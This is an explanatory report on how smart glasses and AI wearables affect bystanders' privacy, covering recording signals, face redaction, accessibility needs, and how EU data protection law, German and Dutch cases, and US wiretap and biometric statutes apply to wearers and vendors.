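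People who are interested in wearing smart glasses often don't want to be recorded by someone else's. *Die Zukunft des Sehens?* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a German survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 43% were interested in wearing smart glasses and 76% did not want others to record them with a pair. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% gave both answers.

*The connected gaze*, a report by a digital sociologist, examines how wearers use the power to record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, commissioned the report and published it in October 2026. It draws on interviews and covers both users' experiences and non-users' fears. Its main finding is that wearers sometimes use the glasses to watch other people and handle evidence. It also found that people differ widely in how well they can use them, which creates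 an imbalance of power between wearers and those they record. These are the author's conclusions and not necessarily the Board's. They suggest a disadvantage to being recorded that is easy to miss when everyone is on good terms. If Ana and her host fall out next year, the host may have a recording of the dinner, while she will have only her memory of it.

Google once offered bystanders a way to withdraw consent after being recorded. In 2022 it tried out prototype glasses with a few dozen employees and selected testers. Any bystander could ask a tester to delete image data, and Google would remove it from all logs, according to PetaPixel's *You Won't Be Allowed to Take Photos With Google's New AR Glasses* (2022). The testers had privacy training, and Google knew who they were. But with millions of pairs on sale, a bystander on a train has to find the wearer before one of them gets off. If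 the footage has reached a vendor, it is also very difficult to prove that the company used it for AI training, according to Theresia Crone, a law student and activist whom Soares interviewed.

### Brighter lights and blurred faces

Wang and colleagues also asked which signals people would add to the existing light. Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the light was enough.

| Preferred signal | Bystanders | Wearers |
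|---|---|---|
| A sound when recording starts | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A clearer visual indicator | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| The wearer tells people | 34.5% | 59.7% |
| A notification on nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The light alone is enough | 6.1% | 18.5% |

Wearers' favourite is the one that depends on their own good manners, and far fewer bystanders chose it.

In a second study, the researchers interviewed ten pairs, each with a specialist in human-computer interaction and an experienced user of camera glasses, and had them rate twelve possible remedies. Nobody took part only as a bystander, so the ratings show what designers and wearers think would work. The two groups disagreed about a ring of coloured lights around the lens, white for video, green for AI and orange for live-streaming. Users gave it 5.7 out of 7 for privacy protection and specialists 3.9. People could tell filming from AI use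 by the colours, but only if they had learned the code. One user described the basic limit of any signal: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

Google's new glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, combine several remedies. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that the recording light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. If sensors detect that someone has covered the light or tampered with it, the camera stops capturing. Hamburg found that Meta's glasses check for a cover only at the start of a video, so it matters whether Google's keep checking during recording. Google also bans advertisements for products that hide or disable such lights. These measures make the light harder to defeat, but they don't help bystanders understand what it means, and blind bystanders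 still can't see it.

Redaction works even if bystanders don't notice the recording. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI, about a scene, software removes other people's faces from the image before Gemini processes it. Google also promises not to use these images to train AI or target advertising. For someone who fears becoming training data, that promise matters more than the redaction, because a picture without a face can still show a tattoo, a name badge or a hospital bed.

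KSL notes that the redaction doesn't apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves. So Ana's face is redacted when the host asks for a recipe, but not when the host films her. Extending the redaction to video would use more power, and one user in the Chinese interviews could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge even without blurring.

The glasses' directional microphones favour the wearer's voice by default, which helps protect a guest who happens to be talking while the owner asks a question. This approach doesn't protect people near a wristband like Bee, which is meant to record both sides of a conversation. Pogorelec describes the glasses' tamper detection, redaction and voice focus as design intentions, and advises organisations to test all three before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material.

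### Detectors, gestures and house rules

Bystanders can use phone apps that detect the Bluetooth signals of nearby smart glasses and raise an alert. These apps cannot detect from the signal whether the glasses are recording, and on a busy street the alerts would soon become a nuisance. Google has explored its own notification system. Juston Payne, a product director there, told CNN that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because the person who receives it has no obvious next step.

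A bystander could refuse recording with an opt-out signal, such as an open palm, clothing with a printed code or an infrared emitter, or a phone that broadcasts a request not to record. Glasses that detect the signal would stop recording or blur the bystander. This works only if manufacturers build their glasses to comply, and none of them has to. None of the users Wang and colleagues interviewed chose gestures for public places, and one objected that gestures shift the burden to the victim. A more elaborate design sends a permission request to each bystander's phone. Users rated it 5.8 for protection and 2.6 for convenience, and one pointed out that at a tourist site it could mean negotiating with a hundred people.

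A rule for the whole place avoids those negotiations. Automatic shut-off in sensitive locations scored highest for privacy protection, with 6.8 from specialists and 6.0 from users. But satellite positioning cannot distinguish between floors of a building, and Payne says a wearer might get around the restriction by putting the phone in airplane mode.

House rules do the same job without the technology. Soares reports that in November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority examined six models of camera glasses and urged venue owners to ban them. The organisers of the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned smart glasses without exception and reminded people with prescription pairs to bring other eyewear, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). With a ban, visitors don't each have to spot a light and confront a stranger. But somebody at the door has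 to recognise the glasses, which most people in HateAid's survey could not confidently do. In a private home, the person who sets the rules may be the one wearing the glasses.

Google's terms of use come closest to requiring consent. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. It is less clear how Google would find out, since a bystander who never noticed the recording can't report it.

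### Recognising people in order to leave them out

Suppose Ana wants no glasses anywhere to store her face. Every pair would need a template of her face to recognise her, so she would have to share what she wanted to withhold with far more parties than one dinner host. Participants in the Chinese study saw this problem in a scheme that would let people register their faces and be notified by a platform whenever they appeared in someone's upload. One specialist called the result "an extremely dangerous dataset".

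The paradox comes from recording everyone by default. A device that removes every face needs face detection but no templates. Google's redaction works this way, and Izadi, who leads the company's work on glasses, told CNN that Google has no plans for face recognition. *Real-time privacy protection for smart glasses* (2025), a developer's post, describes a compromise in which a filter blurs every face except those of people who have said aloud something like "I consent to be captured". Such a filter has to recognize only the people who agreed.

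The default also determines who suffers from mistakes. Suppose a face matcher fails to recognise 1 known face in 50 and wrongly matches 1 pair of strangers in 10,000. If 1,000 people who have registered a refusal walk past, glasses that rely on the list of refusals will record about 20 of them. If the glasses instead blur everyone except five consenting friends, they will make 5,000 comparisons and leave about one passer-by in 2,000 unblurred. The more common error under this second rule is to blur a friend who wouldn't have minded being recorded.

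Printed codes and gestures also avoid face recognition, though they show everyone in the room that the person objects. Face recognition is harder to avoid when someone withdraws consent later. If Ana asks a vendor to delete every image of her, the vendor has to search for her face among everyone else's, unless it never stored any faces.

### Owners who depend on the sensors

Every remedy so far takes something away from the owner, and some owners can't easily give it up. *Wer erkannt wird* (2026), a German blog post about a podcast by the computer magazine c't, describes Karina Henseleit, an adviser on disability and participation who has been blind from birth. Her glasses describe her reflection in the mirror, including any stains on her clothes. She now hesitates about when to wear them. Nico Jurran, a c't editor, says that people who wear such glasses are under general suspicion. A venue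 ban without exceptions would keep out other people's cameras, but it would also deprive her of a description of the room.

Protections for bystanders can also remove information that a disabled owner needs. A deaf or hard-of-hearing person uses live captions to read what other people say, so a filter that kept only the owner's voice would remove the speech they need. A blind person may want to know which friend has just walked in, and redaction would prevent that. The aid would be useless if its owner had to ask everyone in a café before switching it on.

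Such owners may be a small share of the market. In *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), 8% of 103 owners, about eight people, named accessibility support as important when they chose their glasses. But the group's size matters little to the strength of each person's claim. Sighted people get the same information about a room by looking, without anyone's consent.

This argument justifies continuous sensing much better than it justifies keeping the data. Once the device has described a mirror, located some keys or captioned a line of speech, it can discard the images and sound it used. Recognising friends requires stored templates, but the owner can ask friends for permission. The hardest case is an owner with a failing memory, who needs the stored conversations as an aid. Even that need gives the vendor no reason to train on them. Companies also have an incentive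 to apply the argument too broadly. According to *Wer erkannt wird*, Meta wanted to offer face recognition to blind people first and then to everyone.

### Whether public places ever required consent

Anyone who walks down a street accepts that strangers will see and perhaps photograph them. Phones have made that routine, and defenders of smart glasses often argue that the glasses change nothing. In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, the law firm Noerr makes a related argument against German calls for a ban, comparing the debate with the one over Google Street View and warning that Germany could again become an outlier in Europe. Some of the Chinese evidence supports a relaxed rule for public places. For those settings, 80% of the interviewees in both groups chose the ring of lights, and a specialist explained that anything more complex would be too burdensome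 with so many people around.

EFF answers that people nearby can see a phone, while makers design smart glasses to look like ordinary eyewear. The old custom worked partly because a raised phone let others object or step aside. Many people do not feel the custom covers glasses. *Umfrage zeigt* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports a representative Austrian poll in which 69% of people aged 16 and over felt unsettled when someone near them wore smart glasses, including 41% who felt very unsettled. The campaign group #aufstehn, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll.

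People in public accept that a passer-by might look at them and forget them, or keep a snapshot with their unknown face in the background. That does not obviously mean they accept a face template that lets a device pick them out of a crowd months later, or a transcript that lets its owner search for a remark by name. The argument that people in public have accepted being observed also doesn't apply indoors, where much of this equipment operates. Ana, for example, was at a friend's table when she mentioned her diagnosis.

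## Who is responsible to bystanders under European data protection law?

At dinner, Ana can ask her host to stop recording or to delete what the glasses kept, but the host can refuse. Whether she has a legal claim in Europe depends mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It places most of its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for using data about Ana, must tell her about it, and must normally respond if she asks for a copy or for deletion. If there is no controller, she has no one to make these requests to under the GDPR.

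In the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), processing includes capturing, collecting, recording, adapting and storing any information about an identifiable person. A vendor therefore can't avoid the GDPR by keeping a transcript instead of a video, or by discarding a photograph seconds after the AI has described it. The device's owner, however, may be exempt.

### The household exemption in court

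The GDPR does not apply to a person engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone with an address book would need a legal basis for each entry. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, defined the limits of the exemption under a 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, built web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. Without asking them, she described 18 colleagues and their jobs and hobbies in a mildly humorous way, and wrote that one had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that the exemption covers only activities within private or family life, which clearly do not include publishing data on the internet to an indefinite number of people. It also treated the sentence about the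 foot as health data, which gets extra protection. If Ana's host posts her diagnosis on a public page, the host is in Lindqvist's position, but keeping a transcript on the host's phone does not publish it.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, in a continuous loop that only he could access. When someone broke another window with a catapult, he gave the footage to the police, and one of the suspects challenged the recording. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court held that video surveillance that covers a public space, even partially, is not purely personal, because it points outwards from the private setting of the person who runs it. Ryneš was therefore a controller, although he had published nothing. His camera could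 still be lawful, because the Court said that his interest in protecting his home and family could count in his favour.

A European owner whose doorbell camera covers the pavement is in much the same position as Ryneš. A living-room speaker is easier to defend as a household device because it mostly picks up the household and its guests. Glasses are harder to classify. On a street they point outwards all the time, but a phone also points outwards when it takes a holiday photo, and the Board does not treat every such photo as surveillance. *Ryneš* probably applies best to a wearer who records strangers continuously or systematically.

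Sergejs Buivids filmed Latvian police officers in their station while he was giving a statement, and put the video on YouTube. The Court held in *Buivids* (2019) that the household exemption did not cover him, because anyone could watch the video. The GDPR's predecessor protected the officers even though they were on duty. The Court left it to the Latvian courts to decide whether Buivids could rely on a separate exception for journalism. Someone who uses camera glasses to film an argument with a shop assistant and posts the clip for anyone to watch also becomes a controller, and may find it hard to rely on the journalism exception.

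The closest precedent for personal memory is a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland. Without residents' knowledge, members who preached door to door took notes on the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances, as a memory aid for later visits. The Court refused the exemption, partly because preaching reaches beyond the members' private sphere and partly because they passed some of the data to their congregations. A wristband such as Bee keeps similar notes. An owner probably stays exempt when using them to remember what friends said, but loses the exemption when using them to keep track of customers.

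None of these cases involved a company that learned from the recording.

### What the Board decided about owners and vendors

The Board adopted its statement on 13 October 2026. The eight-page text does not bind or name any company (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*), and the Board calls it preliminary. It is still a good guide to what regulators are likely to do, because the national authorities that enforce the GDPR adopted it together.

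According to the statement, a wearer is exempt from the GDPR when sharing a photo or video only with a relative or friend, or when using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. The wearer becomes a controller by posting to a public social media account, or by using the glasses for professional, official or political purposes. A controller must meet all the GDPR's duties, including informing the people in the picture. Even an exempt wearer may break other laws, such as criminal law.

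Much everyday use falls between these examples. A wearer who asks the AI about strangers on a tram and keeps the answer private is neither publishing nor working. For such cases, the Board says only that authorities must read the exemption narrowly and consider the circumstances.

The exemption covers private individuals but not the companies that supply the device or the AI. Under the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. (A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.) According to the Board, an AI provider may therefore be a controller in its own right when someone wearing AI glasses asks about the surroundings and the provider analyses a camera image with other people in it. So if Ana is in view when her host asks the glasses what is on the table, the vendor may owe her every duty under the GDPR even though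 the host may owe her none. She would then have to bring any GDPR claim against the vendor, a company she has never dealt with.

The Board adds that vendors should not rely on their users to meet the vendors' own obligations. Google's terms of use require wearers to get permission before recording. Google can enforce such a clause against its customers, but the clause would not excuse Google from informing bystanders about processing that Google controls.

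It is unclear how a vendor could do so. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board as finding that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate to inform non-users", who have no relationship with the manufacturer. The Board suggests measures including lights visible in many lighting conditions, shutter sounds and designs that look less like ordinary eyewear. It also wants glasses to be unable to record while the light is covered. Meta's glasses would not meet that condition if they behave as Hamburg found, because a wearer could cover the light after starting a video and keep recording.

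Using the same images to train AI is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. In its press release, the EDPB says vendors must ensure that any new processing is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. Consent is hard to get from people the vendor cannot reach, and according to SmarterArticles, the Board regards consent given after the recording as invalid. A vendor might instead rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that allows processing without consent if the vendor's interest outweighs the effects on the people concerned. The Board thinks this would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, because bystanders would not expect it and often do not know they are being recorded.

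That falls short of a prohibition. The Board attributes the difficulty to how little bystanders currently know, so a vendor with a much better warning system could argue that the balance had shifted. The argument would be weak if the warning showed only that a camera was on, because people would still have no reason to expect training.

### Hamburg's case against the wearer

The Hamburg authority's legal assessment, published a month before the Board's statement, holds wearers to a stricter standard. According to PPC Land, the authority accepts that a grandparent who films a birthday party is exempt, but it compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers on public transport to someone with a body-worn camera. Relying on *Lindqvist*, *Ryneš* and *Buivids*, it also denies the exemption where other people suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as covert recording. The wearer is a controller,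 whatever Meta's role, because the wearer chooses to switch the device on and point it at a scene.

Distinctive clothing, a name badge, or a question to the AI that mentions a bystander by name can be enough to identify them, even if their face is hidden. Blurring faces would therefore not always take a recording outside the GDPR.

The authority then considered whether consent or legitimate interest could justify each of three uses of the glasses: taking photos and video, asking the AI questions, and posting to social media.

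Consent has to come before the processing starts. The authority relies here on a 2025 Court of Justice ruling about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority, which held that people being filmed must learn the main points at the time of recording, including who is recording them and why. A dim light does not convey this, so a wearer would have to announce the recording aloud, wear a visible sign or otherwise make sure that people understand. When the wearer asks the AI a question, the people recorded would also have to understand that their data may go to Meta and, if training is on, into its models. Ana's host could explain this over dinner, with some awkwardness, but the commuter could not explain it to everyone on a full tram.

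Legitimate interest does not require consent, but it has three conditions: the wearer must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interest must outweigh the bystander's rights and reasonable expectations. Hamburg found that the wearer fails the third condition in most everyday situations, because the glasses can record covertly, which a raised phone usually can't. A wearer who took independent steps to make people aware of the recording might have a stronger case. The household exemption does not cover posts to a public account, so the wearer needs either consent or a legitimate interest for everyone recognisable in the clip.

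MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the result as a general ban on recording people outside the wearer's close family and friends. Bergt (2026), in *Umstrittene Geräte*, likewise reports that the authority sees hardly any lawful use for the recording function. This is much stricter than how people treat phone cameras, and a court may find it too strict for a tourist whose video has strangers in the background.

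The authority makes a narrow exception for visually impaired wearers. It says their legitimate interests in finding their way, identifying objects and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's, but that each case must be judged separately. One of its reasons is that others can often recognise these wearers by a cane, a guide dog's harness or an armband. That reason is weaker than the rest, because a cane is a sign of poor sight, not of a running camera. The argument from social participation seems stronger, and it could also support an exception for deaf wearers who need captions, though Hamburg's does not cover them.

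Face recognition would make the wearer's legal position worse, because the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify a person, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. The authority says this rule would apply to both the wearer and Meta if Meta switched recognition on. Keeping NameTag's faceprints on the phone would not by itself have made it lawful to match strangers' faces on a train.

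### When the glasses train Meta's models

The authority says the wearer cannot rely on the household exemption if AI training is on, because the data then goes to a global company to develop models, a purpose unrelated to the wearer's private life. The wearer and the company become joint controllers, which means they decide together why and how the data is processed, and each needs a legal basis. Training is on by default in Europe, so by this reasoning an owner can become a joint controller without changing any settings.

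Rulings by the Court of Justice support holding the owner responsible, though that may seem unfair. In 2018 the court held that an organisation with a fan page on Facebook was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data that Facebook gathered from visitors. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it held the same of an online clothes shop whose site had a "Like" button that sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. Neither the organisation nor the shop controlled Facebook's systems, but both had made the collection possible and gained something from it, as the wearer of a device does.

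Those rulings also limit the host's responsibility to Ana. The Court said in the fan-page case that joint responsibility need not be equal, and in *Fashion ID* it held the shop responsible only for collecting and transmitting the data, not for what Facebook did with it later. By that reasoning, the host would be responsible for capturing Ana's voice and sending it to Meta, and Meta alone would be responsible for the training. Both cases also concerned organisations with public websites, so a court might hesitate to place the same duties on a private person who bought the glasses.

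Hamburg found that neither consent nor legitimate interest realistically works as a legal basis for the training itself. Bystanders cannot consent to something they don't know about. Legitimate interest fails because they did not supply the data, have no relationship with Meta and cannot object in time. Meta offers third parties a way to object, but it is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out and has no effect on training already done. The authority also cites a 2024 opinion in which the Board warned that a model can absorb personal data and later reproduce it. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, the Board would regard a model as anonymous only if it were very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data through queries.

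Meta's best precedent is a May 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Cologne. The court rejected a consumer association's request for an urgent injunction and found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Hamburg argues that the ruling depended on facts that don't apply to someone a pair of glasses records on the street. The people in the Cologne case were registered users who had made their posts public, Meta had run information campaigns, and the users could opt out.

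The distinction is persuasive for a voice at a dinner table. It is somewhat less clear-cut than Hamburg suggests, because public posts also include friends and passers-by who never signed up, and Meta could say that the Cologne court still accepted training on those posts. But those people's images were at least already public. PPC Land reports a survey in which only 7% of German Meta users wanted the company to use their data for AI training, so it would be hard to show that bystanders expect such use.

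### Four ways to learn from Ana

The Board and Hamburg mostly had in mind data that reaches a company. If the glasses trained an adapter on Ana's remark and never sent anything out, her host would probably be exempt, because the remark was made among friends at home and nobody published it. The vendor's legal status is unclear. It designed the feature and chose what the device learns, and in the Jehovah's Witnesses case the Court held that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data. But the GDPR's preamble says only that makers of products "should be encouraged" to consider data protection, which suggests that designing a device does not by itself make a company a controller.

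If both arguments go against Ana, local learning leaves her with no controller. Keeping the data on the phone protects it from strangers, but it may also remove her only claim under the GDPR. She would then have to rely on other laws. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's privately spoken words without permission, but it is less certain that this covers a device that transcribes speech without ever storing the sound.

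The case for treating the vendor as the controller is much stronger in federated learning, because the vendor decides what the shared model should learn, when devices train and how the server combines the results. Hamburg's reasoning about the owner applies only in part. It relied on both a purpose outside the owner's private life and the company receiving the raw data, and federated learning involves only the first. It also matters whether an update or the finished weights count as personal data.

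| How the device learns | Is the owner a controller? | Is the vendor a controller? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning never leaves the device | Probably not at home among friends; probably yes for systematic recording in public | Unclear, since it designed the feature but receives no data | Unsettled; no authority appears to have ruled |
| A cloud service answers a question about the scene | Not for purely personal use, according to the Board; yes for most recording of strangers, according to Hamburg | Yes, where it decides why and how to analyse the image | Regulators agree on the vendor and differ in emphasis on the owner |
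| Recordings go to the vendor for training | Yes, jointly with the vendor, according to Hamburg | Yes | Hamburg's view, which a court could reject |
| The device sends federated updates | Possibly, jointly with the vendor | Probably, since it sets the aim and method of training | Unsettled; no authority appears to have ruled |

Even when a vendor is a controller, bystanders can find it hard to exercise their rights against it. The GDPR does not require a company to collect extra information just to identify the person making a request. If Ana demands every clip with her voice in it, the vendor may reply that it has no way to identify her in the recordings.

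### The two German views of the light

Germany's Federal Network Agency and the Hamburg authority disagree about Meta's recording light, partly because they apply different laws. Section 8 of the TDDDG, the German act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, forbids selling a device that looks like an everyday object and is intended for filming or listening to people unnoticed. Breaking that rule is a crime punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison, along with confiscation of the profits, according to Notebookcheck. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the Agency does not currently consider a ban possible, because the light makes recording recognisable.

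In principle, the Agency and Hamburg could both be right. A light might be visible enough that the glasses are not a spy camera, but too weak for a passer-by to learn from it who is filming and why, as consent under the GDPR requires. But Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, has also directly challenged the Agency on the law it enforces. Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns Europe* reports that he called the glasses "disguised cameras" in a television interview and said that a ban could be possible.

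France's CNIL supports Hamburg on the visibility of the light. It considers such lights insufficient because of their limited range, and points out that for some uses there is no light at all. The second point is harder for the Agency to answer. If the second-generation glasses show no light when the wearer asks the AI about the surroundings, the light's visibility during videos is irrelevant to those questions.

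The industry could reply by distinguishing between recording a scene, processing it for a function and storing it, as Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) does. The guide favours better product design and public information over a sales ban. If a court accepted that asking the AI a question involves no recording, the missing light might matter less under section 8. It would still matter under the GDPR, which covers all kinds of processing. Bitkom's own survey found that 82% of people in Germany consider a clearly visible sign of recording important.

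### A reform that could help vendors train

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package known as the data omnibus. The package is still a proposal and is separate from the EU AI Act amendment that came into force in July 2026. According to Soares, the Council's text would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training.

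The Council's version would also drop the unconditional right to object to companies using people's data for AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had originally proposed. It refers instead to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR, under which a person must give reasons related to their own situation and a company can sometimes continue anyway.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the Council's text would reduce people's control over their data and let companies go on training "without obstacles". The second claim seems too strong. Bystanders would miss out on a right the Commission proposed, but their right to object would stay roughly as it is under today's law. Relying on legitimate interest also normally involves a balancing test, which Hamburg says training on bystanders fails. Naming legitimate interest as an available basis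 doesn't decide the outcome of that test in a given case.

The change could still matter a good deal in practice. A company could cite it as a sign that lawmakers regard AI training as a normal use of data, and regulators might find it harder to insist on the Board's sceptical reading. The two versions of the right to object may differ little for bystanders, who can use either one only if they know that a camera recorded them.

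The definition of personal data is also in dispute. In the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the Commission's proposed change to the definition, which they said would narrow it significantly. They were objecting to the Commission's original text, not the Council's later one. A narrower definition could matter most for data that doesn't obviously name anyone, such as a federated update or an unnamed faceprint.

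Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position on smart glasses, citing face recognition and gaps in the protection of bystanders. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, replied that medical uses and help for disabled people do not exempt the glasses from EU law, but said she was confident in the existing rules.

### Cases before the courts

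In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November 2026. It says buyers were not told that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law, and it has started separate proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. If Hamburg is right that wearers are controllers, buyers who get no warning may take on legal duties without knowing it. HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August, based on the ban on disguised cameras. It named managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and asked for an end to German sales of the second-generation Wayfarer. HateAid describes the product as a fully functional camera that looks like a normal pair of glasses. The outcome of the complaint may depend on whether prosecutors accept the Federal Network Agency's view of the light.

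The Dutch case could bring the first result. On 26 November the consumer association Consumentenbond and the foundations Offlimits and The Firewall asked an Amsterdam court to stop Meta from selling its AI glasses. Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026) reports that they want the sales ban to last as long as people can use the glasses to record secretly. They also want changes to glasses already sold and a bar on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands. There is a parallel case against EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group behind Ray-Ban. The court had not ruled by early December, and Soares reports that a decision is expected by 24 December 2026. These are summary proceedings, a fast route to provisional orders, so even a clear win would not finally settle the law.

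Meta told the court that it did not design the glasses for secret filming, that it is not responsible for misuse, and that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). Dutch politicians and the regulator have given Meta some support on the question of a ban. The cabinet said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban. The Dutch data protection authority has advised consumers not to buy the glasses for now, but it does not consider an outright ban the solution. It has also said that owners may share images from the glasses only if everyone pictured has agreed. Unless the authority meant only wider sharing, this is stricter than the Board's position that sharing with one friend is a household matter.

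The Firewall foundation writes in *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta* that Meta immediately uploads images and sound to its cloud without explaining exactly how it will train on them. Hamburg's investigators could not decrypt that traffic, so the claimants cannot cite their work as proof that every recording leaves the phone. The complaint is better supported for questions to the AI, which Meta does process on its servers.

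Meta's point about misuse is a serious answer to the demand for a sales ban. Many lawful products can help someone film in secret, and a court may not want to take the glasses from every owner because some misuse them. The point does not answer the demand about training, however. A wearer who asks what a sign says is using the glasses as Meta intended, and Meta decides whether to train on the faces and voices around the sign. The court could therefore leave the glasses on sale and still order Meta to stop training on the people they record. To comply, Meta would need to know which recordings come from the Netherlands and which contain bystanders, and it might find it easier to exclude everything that Dutch owners' glasses send.

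## What protection does United States law give bystanders?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. If Ana's dinner had taken place there, she would need a specific statute covering what her host's glasses did. For her remark about epilepsy, the obvious candidates are the laws on recording conversations, which are decades older than smart glasses.

### One person's permission or everyone's

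The federal Wiretap Act lets someone who takes part in a conversation record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states follow this rule, known as one-party consent. Louisiana is one of them, according to WBRZ's *Smart glasses could be restricted with proposed law*. In most of the country, then, a host who wears a recording wristband at dinner can lawfully record Ana, because the host is part of the conversation. The host's consent generally covers the vendor as well, since federal law requires consent from only one participant.

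The legal position changes if the host leaves the wristband on the table and goes to open some wine. If Ana then tells another guest about her diagnosis, nobody in that conversation has agreed to a recording. Recording it can be illegal even in a one-party state, if the two guests could reasonably expect that no device was picking up their words. But the federal ban covers only intentional interception, so a host who forgot the wristband has a good defence.

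About a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording. In California, recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties is a crime, and the person recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an official analysis of a bill on wearables, defines a communication as confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that someone in it wants to keep it among those present. It is not confidential if they may reasonably expect others to overhear or record it.

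Ana's remark at a friend's table probably qualifies, but the same remark in a packed restaurant might not. The definition also depends on what people expect. If most guests in 2030 assume that somebody's glasses are transcribing, a court could find that it is no longer reasonable for them to expect to go unrecorded. The law would then protect them less, even though the statute had not changed.

These laws also protect only conversations, so they don't apply when a wearer silently photographs Ana and asks the AI about her. California separately makes it a crime to secretly film people who are undressed, and it lets people sue over the use of intrusive devices to capture private activity, but neither rule would normally cover a picture of someone eating dinner.

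### When the vendor counts as an eavesdropper

A vendor that receives a recording can argue that it is only the owner's tool, and is no more an eavesdropper than a tape recorder or its manufacturer would be. Federal judges in California have disagreed about when this argument works under the state's wiretapping law.

In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge treated a company whose software recorded what visitors did on another firm's website as an extension of that website, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the company used the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked only whether the software supplier was capable of using the recording for its own purposes. That judge relied on the wording of the statute, which separately forbids reading a communication without consent and using what one learns from it. If plaintiffs had to prove use to show illegal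 reading, the ban on reading would add almost nothing to the ban on use.

*Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to AI. Customers who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over Google software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it only supplied a tool to those companies. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own models. They did not have to show that Google had done so. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

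If a judge looks for actual use, Google's promise not to train on images from its new glasses would, if kept, be close to a full defence. The promise would help much less under the capability test, because a company that holds a recording can usually find a way to use it. The capability test seems better suited to bystanders, who cannot find out what a vendor did with a recording. But under it, almost any cloud service could count as an eavesdropper, including one that never looks at what it stores.

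*Ambriz* was about telephone calls, so its reasoning applies most easily to products that record calls, such as Nothing's earbuds. A claim about an in-person conversation would more naturally rely on California's rule on confidential communications. If the recording never leaves the owner's phone, the vendor has little capability to use it, so the owner is the main person to sue.

AI note-takers, which join online meetings and transcribe them, come closer to Ana's position. Justin Brewer, a Californian who had no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, sued it in August 2025 after its software joined a Zoom meeting he attended. His complaint alleges that Otter recorded people who had never agreed to its terms and used their conversations to train its speech recognition. The federal court in northern California later combined his case with similar ones. The allegations raise the question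 of whether an account holder can accept a vendor's terms on behalf of everyone else in the meeting, which seems unlikely in a state that requires everyone's consent.

### Faceprints and voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects faces and voices more directly. Before a private entity collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. An entity that possesses such data must also publish a schedule for destroying it no later than three years after the person's last contact with the entity. The act can cover a face template computed from an ordinary photograph, though not the photograph itself.

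Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that the person does not need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. This greatly helps bystanders, who would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm from a stored faceprint. Texas also has a biometric law, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

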